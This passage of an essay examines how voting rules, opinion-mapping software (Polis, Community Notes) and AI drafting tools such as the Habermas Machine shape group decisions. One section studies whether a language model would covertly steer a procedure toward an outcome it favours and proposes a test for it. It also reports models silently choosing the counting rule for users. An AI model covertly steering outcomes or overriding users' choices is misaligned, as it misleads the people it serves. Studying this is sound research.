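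Ali repeated each game with an added display showing the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, and the number of successful agreements rose from 6 to 31. A proposer picking plans at random would do about as well, since two of the four plans helped everyone. The model already had a reason to work out which offers would pass, and the instructions and payoff table gave it enough information to do so, but it failed. Both models date from 2025, so their mistakes are weak evidence about what the strongest current models can do.

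Onami and colleagues gave models another kind of proposal power by having them act as a bureau that knew the true cost of a programme and proposed its size and budget to a committee that did not. In theory, a bureau in this position gets a programme between one and two times as large as the committee would choose with full information. Two of the four models got programmes in that range, at 1.45 and 1.89 times the committee's ideal size. The third got 0.97 times the ideal, and the fourth got about a sixth of it.

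A model that can write and run code does not need to work out an agenda by reasoning alone. The marking method for the amendment procedure takes only a few lines of code, so a convener could use even a model that bargains poorly to find an order.

### Language models as voters

When several AI agents work on a task together, the developer must choose how they settle disagreements. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) compared voting, consensus and a single agent acting as judge. Consensus worked better on questions that mainly required knowledge, while voting and judging worked better on logic questions. The choice of protocol can therefore affect the result even when nobody has a stake in it.

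Developers often choose simple rules. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, cite a survey of 52 multi-agent systems in which 68 per cent left the decision to one agent or used plurality voting. None used a rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. They also describe research in which such rules made groups of agents more accurate and more robust when some agents were corrupted, but note that the research did not test strategic voting.

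Models' votes can also depend on the order in which the prompt lists the options, a weakness that the theory of agendas leaves out. Kaesberg describes earlier research that found this effect, though stronger models were more consistent. It can occur even in a single simultaneous vote, where the order should make no difference. Whoever writes the prompt could run the vote in several orders and keep the one that favours a chosen option.

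Models' votes may also be less stable than people's. In *NomicLaw* (2025), where models proposed rules and voted on them, agents in mixed groups changed their vote between consecutive rounds 72 per cent of the time. This instability would make an elaborate plan hard to carry out, but a manipulator who can rerun the vote could repeat it until it produced the result they wanted.

### Would a model manipulate a procedure on its own?

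None of these experiments shows a model choosing a procedure to reach a result that the model itself prefers. Ali told the representatives to pursue their groups' interests, so the games measure how well a model follows that instruction, not whether it would act that way without it.

Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, comes closer to testing what models are disposed to do. Du gave three recent models the ratings of two people who had to choose one of five options together. In 1,200 cases, two reasonable rules led to different choices. For example, if two friends rate one restaurant 10 and 3 and another 6 and 6, the first has the higher total, but the second is better for the less satisfied friend.

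| Who should decide how to combine the ratings? | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request doesn't say | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| The users | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| The model | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table shows how often each model picked an option without first asking the users anything more. The models nearly always chose the rule themselves unless the users had reserved that choice. All three could apply either rule perfectly when told to, but they differed in which rule's winner they tended to pick. A convener who asks a model for "the group's choice" is therefore letting it choose the counting rule, probably without noticing. The models had no stake in the outcome, so this isn't manipulation.

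To test for manipulation, researchers would first have to find an outcome that a model reliably favours without instructions, such as one charity over two others. They would then let it choose the procedure but not the result. The housing co-operative's nine ballots would work well, since plurality elects A, the Borda count elects B and instant runoff elects C. The researchers would ask the model to pick a fair counting rule for these ballots three times, with its favoured charity as A, then B, then C. A model judging only the rules should pick the same one each time, while a model steering the result would switch rules so that its favoured charity won. A model picking rules at random would match the steering pattern once in 27 attempts on average, so the test would need many sets of ballots.

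The researchers would also have to check that the model can steer the result, by telling it to make a particular charity win. If it can't, its failure to steer in the main test would not show whether it is disposed to. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a similar test for voters in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* A program works out the effect of every ballot a model could cast in 600 small elections, and the prompts ask the model to vote sincerely in some cases and strategically in others. The team has published the design and its baselines but no results for language models.

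Another version of the charity test would hide the ballots until the model had chosen a rule. If its choice of rule depended on its favourite only when it could see the ballots, that would be strong evidence of steering. The model's explanations would be much weaker evidence, because there is a respectable argument for each of the three rules.

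## How do opinion-mapping algorithms shape the result they report?

Public bodies already use software that makes procedural choices like these when they consult people. Most of it relies on fairly simple statistics instead of language models. The best-known example is Polis, an open-source web application from 2012. Governments in Taiwan, Finland, the Netherlands and elsewhere have used it, and Anthropic has used it to draft principles for its models.

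A Polis conversation ends with a map that groups participants by how they voted and a ranking of statements by how widely the groups accept them. The number of groups depends partly on the software. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, notes that facilitators, journalists and researchers usually report this number first, as a finding about the public.

### From votes to a map

The convener writes a prompt and some seed statements. Participants then see one short statement at a time and agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to anyone.

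According to *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper co-written by the software's developers, the software enters votes in a table with one row per participant and fills each empty cell with the average of the votes cast on that statement. It generally leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.

If there are 100 statements, each person's row of votes is a point in 100 dimensions, too many to draw. Principal component analysis, a standard method, finds the flat surface on which the points are most spread out and projects everyone onto it. People who voted alike usually land close together. Those who cast few votes would bunch near the centre, because most of their row consists of averages, so the software pushes them outwards. Someone who voted on 25 of the 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as she otherwise would.

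The software then uses k-means clustering to sort people into groups. This method places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that best combines closeness within groups with distance between them.

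The last step is to score each statement for consensus. The software estimates the share of each group that agrees with the statement and multiplies the shares together. If 80 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another agree, the score is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.

Grossi questions several of these steps. Filling empty cells attributes views to people who never expressed them. Principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and k-means can put a person in a group whose centre is far from her own position. The empty cells matter most in large conversations. Gelauff estimates that in large conversations where participants faced more statements than they could finish, the median participant voted on only 15 per cent of them. Small and colleagues call their own correction for missing votes "somewhat ad hoc".

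### Which statements people see

Gelauff collected data from 271 Polis conversations and analysed 119 that had at least 100 participants and a clear voting period. The study also reconstructs the routing rule from the source code. Each statement has a priority, and its chance of appearing next is proportional to that priority:

priority = [agree rate × (1 − pass rate) × (1 + extremity) × novelty]²

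The agree rate is the number of agreements plus one, divided by the number of responses plus two. The pass rate is calculated the same way, using passes instead of agreements. Extremity measures how strongly a statement separates people on the map. Novelty starts at 9 for a statement with no responses, falls to 5 after five responses and to 3 after ten, and approaches 1 as responses accumulate.

The formula treats agreement and disagreement very differently. This table compares statements that have had ten responses each, if their extremity is the same:

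| Ten responses | Agree rate | Pass rate | Priority, if ten disagreements = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 11/12 | 1/12 | 121 |
| Five agree, five disagree | 6/12 | 1/12 | 36 |
| All disagree | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1 |
| All pass | 1/12 | 11/12 | 1/121 |

After 30 responses, the gap between unanimous agreement and unanimous disagreement grows from 121 times to 961.

If ten residents all want to keep cars in the town centre, they would all accept "cars should stay" and reject "cars should go". Their votes on the two statements express the same opinion, but the first gets 121 times the priority of the second. People with an unpopular view therefore have trouble getting it shown to others, even if many of those others would have agreed.

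The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit organisation behind Polis, explains in *Comment Routing* that it designed the formula to show statements that are new, may foster consensus, or may help to place people on the map. It treats frequent passes as a sign that a statement is unclear or irrelevant, but acknowledges a debate about whether people also pass on expert opinions because of the technical language. If so, three early passes could sharply reduce a well-informed proposal's chance of being shown, because with three responses each, a statement that everyone passed on has 1/256 of the priority of one that everyone accepted.

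Whether the tilt towards agreement is a fault depends on what Polis is for. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* concedes that observers have reasonably asked whether Polis surveys a population or develops consensus. A facilitator trying to build consensus might well show people the statements they are likely to accept, but doing so in a survey would be a bias. In Gelauff's data, 82 per cent of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement, but this does not show how much routing contributed, because people may prefer to write statements that others will like.

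A software error may help to answer that question. From March 2025 to July 2026, Polis gave every available statement the same priority instead of applying the formula, as it had before January 2018. Conversations in that period therefore ran under a different procedure from the one the developers had published, apparently by accident. Gelauff suggests comparing these conversations with others, but has not yet done so.

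Polis also affects the votes themselves by automatically recording a statement's author as agreeing with it. Gelauff used authors' other votes to predict whether they agreed with their own statements, and predicted disagreement in 18.5 per cent of the cases with enough data. Some of those predictions must be wrong, but people may also submit a view they oppose to see how others respond.

### How many camps there appear to be

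Polis updates its map while the conversation is running, and each update starts from the previous one. This is fast and keeps the map from changing abruptly with every vote. But the final map can also depend on the order in which votes and moderation decisions arrived, so two conversations could end with identical votes and different groups.

Gelauff tested how much the earlier updates affect the number of groups by grouping the final votes without them, keeping the same range of two to five groups. The number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, rising in 33 and falling in 9.

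| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recomputed from the final votes (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.6% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 10.7% |

Gelauff cautions that the recomputed numbers are not more correct than the reported ones. Choosing the number of groups is hard even with complete data. But in more than a third of these cases, the software would have reported a different number of groups if it had used only the final votes.

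Gelauff also could not reproduce the reported groupings from the data that Polis exports, because the exports leave out the earlier states of the map. Randomness in the software was not the main obstacle, because when Gelauff reran the calculation from six random starting points, the groups were identical in 97.8 per cent of cases.

The result also depends on the number of groups the selection step can return, which is limited to between two and five. It will divide even a public that broadly agrees into at least two groups, and it cannot identify a sixth group if one exists.

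The grouping affects the consensus scores as well as the picture. Suppose 100 people form two groups of 50, and the software then splits the second group into two groups of 25.

| | First group | Second group | Score with two groups | Second group after the split | Score with three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 90% agree | 50% agree | 0.45 | 96% and 4% | 0.03 |
| Statement Y | 64% agree | 64% agree | 0.41 | 64% and 64% | 0.26 |

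With the same votes, X ranks above Y when the algorithm sorts participants into two groups, and far below Y when it sorts them into three. The measure gives each group something close to a veto, so which participants have that power depends on how the algorithm groups them. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* says that the measure "can vary significantly" with the groups chosen.

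Even with fixed groups, the formula for consensus is open to dispute. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, compare Polis with Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya. Remesh scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, while Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates together. For example, two statements might each have 60 supporters across a group of 70 people and a group of 30. The first has 42 supporters in the large group and 18 in the small one, which is 60 per cent of each. The second has 30 supporters in each group, which is 43 per cent of the large group and everyone in the small one. Remesh ranks the first statement higher, by 0.60 to 0.43, while Polis ranks the second higher, by 0.43 to 0.36.

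Blair and colleagues mainly criticize both platforms for relying on a single division of the participants, which can miss other important divides. They propose averaging over many divisions, and found that the resulting scores are much more robust to missing votes than Polis's. Small and colleagues might answer that a single map is easier for the public to understand, but Venkat's trial suggests that people felt better represented by a method that doesn't draw one.

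### What the convener controls

Conveners choose whom to invite and which statements people can vote on. Gelauff measured how they used some of these powers.

| Power | How conveners used it |
|---|---|
| Write seed statements before the opening | Median of 23, which made up 17.6% of all statements by the end of the median conversation |
| Require approval before a new statement appears ("strict" moderation) | 59 of the 115 conversations with a known policy |
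| Add statements midway | 61% of conversations, with a median of 9 additions |
| Reject participants' statements | About 45% of all submissions, but much less in the typical conversation |

Participants are not told whether the convener has rejected their statement. The overall rejection rate is high because a few very large conversations dominate it. Among conversations where participants could finish most of the available statements, the median rejection rate was 14 per cent. Among those where they could not, it was 30 per cent.

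Seed statements probably have more influence than their share of all statements suggests. Small and colleagues note that early statements collect more votes. Seeds are also more divisive, since 29 per cent of votes on them were disagreements, compared with 17 per cent for statements by participants. The algorithm builds the map from differences between people's votes, so if a convener seeds a conversation about traffic with statements on parking charges, the map may group people mainly by their views on parking charges. Gelauff did not test this directly.

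A convener who wants to reword a statement has to reject it and add a new one, and the exported data does not link the two. Gelauff found that 9.8 per cent of the statements conveners added midway closely resembled an earlier statement by a participant, while only 0.2 per cent resembled a later one. Many of the additions that resembled earlier statements may be corrected typos. But a small wording change can turn a divisive statement into an acceptable one, and the participant who wrote the original would not know about the change.

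The changed group counts show that the results are sensitive to procedure, but none of this is evidence that anyone manipulated a conversation. The developers had ordinary engineering reasons for building each map on the previous one. Gelauff counted the groups but did not check whether the most widely accepted statements changed, so the effect on any decision is unknown.

The evidence on moderation is mildly reassuring. Statements that conveners rejected after at least ten votes had drawn 9.3 percentage points less agreement than comparable statements in the same conversation. Most of that gap came from passes rather than disagreement, which is more consistent with conveners removing confusing or irrelevant statements than with suppressing controversial ones. However, this comparison doesn't cover statements rejected before anyone could vote on them, and a careful manipulator would reject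 statements at that stage.

The exports also rarely record when a convener changed a setting or rejected a statement. If a convener watched the map and removed statements until the camps looked right, the data would show the removals but not why the convener made them.

Gelauff recommends that conveners run their own analysis after voting ends, because the final map may not be the best one. This is sound statistical advice, but conveners who don't fix the method in advance could try several groupings and publish the most convenient one.

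### From the map to a decision

The best-known case of a Polis result reaching government is a 2015 consultation on Uber by vTaiwan, a public participation process that civic technologists ran in Taiwan. According to Small and colleagues, nearly 2,000 people took part and 100 of them submitted almost 200 statements. After moderation, and after people who had cast fewer than seven votes were removed, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained.

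The software found two groups, one for Uber and one against it. Both groups agreed that drivers should have liability insurance and that regulation should be fair. Facilitators used the results to inform face-to-face talks about regulation.

Small and colleagues' account also shows how much the result depended on wording. The anti-Uber group tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. Taxi quality would have looked like a dividing line if only the first statement had been on the list, and like common ground if only the second had been.

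Moderators removed about half the statements because they were unclear or irrelevant, or because they repeated a sentiment already present. The developers had advised them to limit the number of statements quite strictly, since Polis did not yet have its routing formula. Judging that a sentiment is "already present" is the same as judging that two options are clones, and it is just as easy to get wrong.

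Small and colleagues call vTaiwan their most consequential work with government, and Blair and colleagues say that Polis informed Taiwan's national policy on ride-sharing. But the map was one step in a longer process that included negotiation between the parties. Readers cannot tell from the developers' account what the government would have decided without the map or with a different one.

In Austria, five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 people supplied input to the national climate assembly, the Klimarat, which met over six weekends in 2022. The conversations ran alongside the assembly and could have influenced policy only through its members, who could question or ignore what they received. This is a safeguard against a misleading map, provided the members know how the software made it. Gelauff reports the scale of the exercise but does not trace its effect on the assembly's recommendations.

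### Community Notes, where the score decides

People can set aside Polis's results, but Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, applies its results automatically. Users write short notes that correct or add context to posts, other users rate the notes, and an algorithm selects which ones the public sees. The algorithm is designed to publish notes that users who usually disagree with each other find helpful.

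The main model predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The software estimates all the terms from the ratings alone. If only people on one side like a note, the viewpoint term can account for their ratings, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. If both sides like it, the viewpoint term can't account for the ratings, so the helpfulness score rises.

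According to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X publishes a note only if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint value is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes several further checks. The note's status can change for two weeks and then locks. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that a score of −0.08 or less marks a note as not helpful. Notes that score between the two cut-offs are labelled "needs more ratings". X publishes about 9 per cent of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post.

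The 0.40 threshold is stricter for notes with few ratings. The model pulls every score towards zero, as if each note had also received about nine neutral ratings, to limit the influence of a handful of votes. To reach a score of 0.40, a note with ten ratings needs an average of 0.76, after allowing for generosity and viewpoint, while a note with 50 ratings needs 0.47. Laprevotte found that, of about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every other test in the main model, a third would reach the threshold if they received enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Many never will, because ratings often stop early; among the older notes in this position, 44 per cent received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

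This design makes it harder for a small group to get a note published, but it also means that a favourable rating can stop publication. Each new rating raises the total that the note needs by 0.40, so a rating worth only 0.30 can leave a borderline note short of that total.

### Changing the threshold or the model

X has changed its rules more than once. In November 2025, it added a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has assessed them.

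Laprevotte tested how much the rule matters by replaying 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026 under an alternative based on X's past decisions.

| | Notes |
|---|---|
| Published by X | 91,670 |
| Published by the alternative rule | 105,019 |
| Published by both | 69,074 |
| Published only by X | 22,596 |
| Published only by the alternative | 35,945 |

About a quarter of the notes that X published would not have appeared under the alternative. X sometimes shows notes to randomly chosen users, whose ratings give a rough check on quality. Their ratings were favourable 86.5 per cent of the time for notes that only X published and 85.8 per cent for notes that only the alternative would have published. This is good evidence of procedural sensitivity, because neither rule's choices were clearly worse. However, it comes from a replay, and publishing a note may change how people rate it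 afterwards.

Lowering the 0.40 threshold is a cruder change. When Laprevotte lowered it in a copy of the main model until the copy added as many notes as the alternative rule, the added notes were largely different, and random raters liked them less. The same happened when Laprevotte weakened the pull towards zero.

The model also assumes that one line is enough to describe people's viewpoints. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested this in *Two Fault Lines* by refitting the main model to 212.9 million ratings. Adding a second line improved predictions of ratings not used in the fitting, while a third added almost nothing. They interpret the first line as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, though they infer the second label from where topics fall on that line.

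Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people along the first line, X had published 71.5 per cent of those that also caused little division along the second, but only 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most. A note on vaccines can win support from both left and right and still go unpublished because people who distrust health agencies reject it.

Andreou and Sirivianos warn that X could not publish these notes just by adding a second line to the model. It would also have to change the publication rule, because the notes' helpfulness scores are low either way. Requiring agreement across both divides would be stricter than the present system, while requiring it across either one would be more lenient. X's documentation says that it uses a single line to avoid overfitting, which means mistaking noise for a pattern. Although that reason is technical, the choice still determines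 which kinds of disagreement a note has to overcome.

### AI note writers

Since July 2025, X has let outside users connect AI systems that write notes. Human users rate these notes, and the same algorithm decides which to publish. The AI systems can therefore propose notes but not vote on them. But their notes still compete for raters' attention, and a note that gets too few ratings isn't published, however good it is. If AI systems add notes faster than people can rate them, more good notes could remain unpublished.

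*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes that succeed had been broadly falling since May 2024, more than a year before AI writers arrived, so they did not start the decline.

Comparing AI and human writers also raises a measurement problem. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) compares notes by humans, by AI and by both together, using the main model's helpfulness score. The score is a sensible measure of success on X, but it depends on the model's assumptions about viewpoint. A developer who trained an AI writer to maximise the score would be training it to satisfy the publication rule, which may not be quite the same as training it to inform readers.

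Meta has introduced its own Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta decides how ratings determine which notes are published, although its *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, states: "Meta does not decide what gets rated or written – the community does." According to Laprevotte, Meta's system publishes 6 per cent of proposed notes and its code is closed, so outsiders cannot rerun the ratings under another rule, which they can do with X.

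## How do AI-written summaries and group statements shape the choice?

On X, AI systems write notes and people's ratings determine which ones are shown. In other settings, a model writes the text that a group adopts as its position or that officials read instead of the original submissions. Whoever drafts that text has proposal power, because a group can endorse only what someone proposes.

Suppose five people discuss whether to lower the voting age from 18 to 16. Two want to lower it, two want to keep it, and one wants a trial in local elections but would otherwise keep it at 18. The trial is the other four people's second choice, so it would beat either alternative 3 to 2 in a head-to-head vote. If a model drafts only two statements, one for each side, the group will vote 3 to 2 to keep the age at 18.

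The take-it-or-leave-it setter got her way by making the only proposal. A drafter who offers a dozen versions gives people more options, but has the same power to exclude an idea by leaving it out of every version.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a position

The Habermas Machine uses one model to draft group statements, then holds a simulated election over the drafts, followed by a real one. Designers make choices at every step that could change the result. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, typically in groups of five. Each group spent about 15 minutes on a question, and its members never spoke to one another.

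| Step | What happens | Choices that could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A language model wrote about 5,500 questions from a few examples, and the researchers vetted them | The examples, and the grounds for dropping a question |
| Opinions | Each person privately writes 10 to 200 words | Whether people see evidence or hear one another first |
| Drafting | A language model writes candidate statements, for example 32 of them | The model's training, and how varied the drafts are |
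| Prediction | A reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts | Whose past rankings the model learned from |
| Simulated election | Schulze's rule combines the predicted rankings | The counting rule, and how many drafts go through |
| Real election | People rank the drafts they are shown, under the same rule | Whether they can reject all of them |
| Revision | People criticise the winner, and the system drafts and counts again | The number of rounds |

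Schulze's rule resists clones, but it cannot make up for a narrow set of drafts. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system had no special mechanism to make the drafts diverse beyond avoiding exact duplicates. If all 32 drafts express the same compromise, even a fair vote can only select a version of that compromise.

The simulated election decides which drafts people see. Participants can overrule the reward model's ranking of the drafts that get through, but they can't bring back one that it discarded. When the developers removed parts of the system to test what each contributed, the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement. They also warn that the reward model may predict less accurately for people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English. Those people's simulated votes would then be less likely to match their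 actual preferences.

The developers suggest that a different counting rule could amplify minority voices. A convener might have good reasons to use such a rule, but one who already knew which side was in the minority could also choose it to help that side.

### How people judged the statements

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement that their group preferred to the machine's. Groups still preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against the mediators' 105, but people agreed with them more even after the researchers controlled for length.

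A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's one-page summary nevertheless lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages, which the detailed results do not support.

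In the main experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. To check whether people simply liked whatever came last, the researchers ran another 50 groups in which some of the later statements ignored the critiques. Statements that used the critiques ranked higher, so the critiques did improve them.

The researchers also measured how much weight each statement gave to the minority. They used software to place every opinion and statement on a line running from "disagree" to "agree". On a scale where the majority's average opinion is 0 and the minority's is 100, the first statements averaged about 29, matching the minority's average share of 29 per cent. After the critiques, the statements moved to about 36, so they gave the minority more than its proportional weight.

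This is encouraging, but the measure is rough. The position of a person's text on the line explained only 41 per cent of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed. A statement at 36 could also still leave out the minority's main reason.

### How opinions moved

Before and after the discussions, participants rated how much they agreed with a position on each issue. The gap between the shares of people on the larger and smaller sides grew by about eight percentage points, so groups became less divided. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge.

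People moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. So a minority could gain extra weight in the text while losing members.

Tessler and colleagues then recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, ethnicity and several other characteristics. All groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change.

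A slant in the machine's statements could have caused such shifts. The researchers checked whether groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side moved further towards agreement, and found no reliable link. But the estimate was in the direction a slant would produce, and it was too imprecise to rule out an effect. On asylum, a bias that shifted support by two points would have been enough to turn a minority into a majority.

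The researchers could only compare groups that happened to see different statements, because they had not slanted any on purpose. A stronger test would give randomly chosen groups a deliberately slanted statement and compare their later votes with those of other groups. The earlier charity experiment, in which AI facilitators shifted some donations, came closer to this test.

### Scaling up from five people to a thousand

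In 2026 the developers proposed a way to use the machine with much larger groups. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then look for agreement among the ten tables in each cluster, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level, which is easier than checking one text against a thousand opinions.

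The seating plan can also affect the outcome in this design. Suppose each statement follows the majority at its level. A position then needs six of the ten clusters, six tables in each of those clusters and six people at each of those tables, which is 6 × 6 × 6, or 216 people out of 1,000. A convener who knew everyone's views could seat 216 supporters so that they prevailed over 784 opponents, much as Plott and Merlob's designer did with subcommittees.

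Random seating would make such a result extremely unlikely. But seating people by neighbourhood, which might seem natural for a local issue, could concentrate or scatter one side's supporters without anyone intending it. The real threshold would also differ, because the machine's statements do not simply follow the majority.

### What summaries leave out

A group can criticise a poor statement from the Habermas Machine, but people who send comments to a public body often never see the summary that officials read. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well language models write such summaries. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions by asking 300 Americans for their views on each of ten questions, on topics such as tariffs, tipping and vaccination. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and judged how well an AI summary represented it.

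The researchers trained a scoring model on these judgments, then applied it to summaries by 18 language models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its scores correlated only moderately with people's judgments, at about 0.48, but the correlation was only about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model they tried as a judge.

The analysis of minorities used 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and defined a minority in two ways. Opinions were scored from 0 to 1 on how well the summaries represented them, and the table shows how much lower minority opinions scored than others.

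| Definition of minority | Effect of tariffs | How AI has changed your life |
|---|---|---|
| People who believed that most Americans disagreed with them | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| People whose text was unusual, according to software | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The researchers then applied the second definition to all ten original questions. The average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 when they picked the "minority" at random. For scale, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.05 to 0.1 on this measure. The gap hardly varied between models, so switching from one to another would not have helped much. All 18 date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may do better.

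Neither definition of a minority quite captures the losing side of a dispute. On tariffs, the software looked for texts that were unusual within each camp, so it found unusual reasons, such as the idea that tariffs restart conversations about race. On the other question, it picked out someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, whom a short summary for policymakers can reasonably leave out. Those who believed they were in the minority overlapped by less than 10 per cent with those the software picked out, and some of them were only unsure what tariffs would do. The findings are therefore good evidence that summaries favour typical reasons, but weaker evidence that they under-represent the smaller side.

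When the researchers gave two of the models lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions, an opinion's position in the list had no consistent effect on how well it fared, although the paper's introduction mentions order bias as a finding. A convener would therefore probably gain little by moving favourable comments to the top. But the researchers did not test extreme arrangements, such as putting every opposing opinion first.

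### Sorting responses into themes

Governments have reason to use such tools because they already collect more input than they can process, Beth Noveck writes in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, and AI can often do in hours what once took teams of people days or weeks. She also argues that every time input is compressed, the compression determines what an institution comes to know. In Britain, a government tool called Consult sorts responses to public consultations into themes, which officials then check.

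The list of themes can affect what officials conclude even if the software puts every response under the right theme. Suppose 1,000 people respond to a plan for a new road. 400 support it because it would shorten their journeys. The other 600 oppose it, 250 because of its effect on the countryside, 200 because of the cost and 150 because of the noise.

If the software sorts responses by reason, "shorter journeys" is by far the largest theme, even though most people oppose the road. If it groups the objections together, opposition is the largest theme, with 600 responses. An official who checks whether each response belongs in its theme will find no mistakes either way. The official would notice the difference only by asking why the list has four themes instead of two, just as a reader of a Polis map would have to ask about the number of groups.

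Sorting by reason may still be the better choice, because it shows officials what they would have to change to win people over, but they shouldn't treat the size of a theme as a vote count.

### Agents that deliberate for absent people

Some systems also let AI write the opinions. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for absent users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the answers. At intervals the user sets, it joins open discussions, writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the candidate statements. Schulze's rule determines the winner. By May 2026, the platform had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations.

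Any agent can add a candidate statement if it finds that an important position is missing. This spreads out the drafting power that a single model has in the Habermas Machine. In the voting-age example, the fifth person's agent could have proposed the trial.

But the agents may not be very independent. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with "Technical safety governance is". On a similarity measure where 1 means identical, opinions written without consultation averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had just interviewed its user on the topic. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the comparison is tentative. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar, at 0.747. Low and colleagues suspect that the models' own default views are influencing the opinions,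 in which case a hundred agents would represent far fewer than a hundred separate opinions.

Users can correct their agents, and a weekly email asks them to review the action that most risks misrepresenting them. But only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform had ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied or simply never checked.

Habermolt inserts a statement that arrives late in the middle of each existing agent's ranking, which Low and colleagues call an unbiased starting position. This placement can decide the result. In a hypothetical case, three agents have ranked statements A, B and C when a new statement N arrives. A programmer could put N just above or just below each agent's second-ranked statement, since both positions are in the middle.

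| Agent | Original ranking | N just above the middle | N just below the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | A, N, B, C | A, B, N, C |
| Second | B, C, A | B, N, C, A | B, C, N, A |
| Third | C, A, B | C, N, A, B | C, A, N, B |
| Result for N | | Beats every rival 2 to 1 | Loses to every rival 2 to 1 |

N wins or comes last before any agent has considered it. The effect shrinks as the list grows, and agents can later move N. But Low and colleagues found only one recorded ranking per agent in each deliberation, which they take as a sign that agents rarely revise their rankings.

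They also compared ten ways of producing a final statement, using the opinions from ten deliberations. The baseline was a statement that a single model wrote when asked for the majority's position. Two AI judges estimated how often agents would prefer each statement to this baseline, and rated how ready each statement was to be acted on, from 1 to 5.

| Method | Preferred, GPT judge | Preferred, Claude judge | Ready to act on, GPT judge | Ready to act on, Claude judge |
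|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, asked for the majority's position | baseline | baseline | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Habermolt's own method | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |

An instruction to be specific roughly doubled the statement's practical content. Low and colleagues conclude that agents did not recognise the specific statement as their own, but only the GPT judge's results support this. The Claude judge's results indicate that agents strongly preferred it to the baseline. A developer who used only one judge could therefore choose either prompt, depending on the judge.

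### Does aiming for agreement hide conflict?

Critics of the Habermas Machine object more to its goal than to any particular bias. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández notes that participants act only four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate, and never argue with one another. Every discussion ends with a winning statement, so a group cannot conclude that its members' positions are irreconcilable. He argues that this design rests on a misreading of Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher it is named after. In Palomo Hernández's interpretation, Habermas expects people to be open to agreement when they argue but does not require them to reach it.

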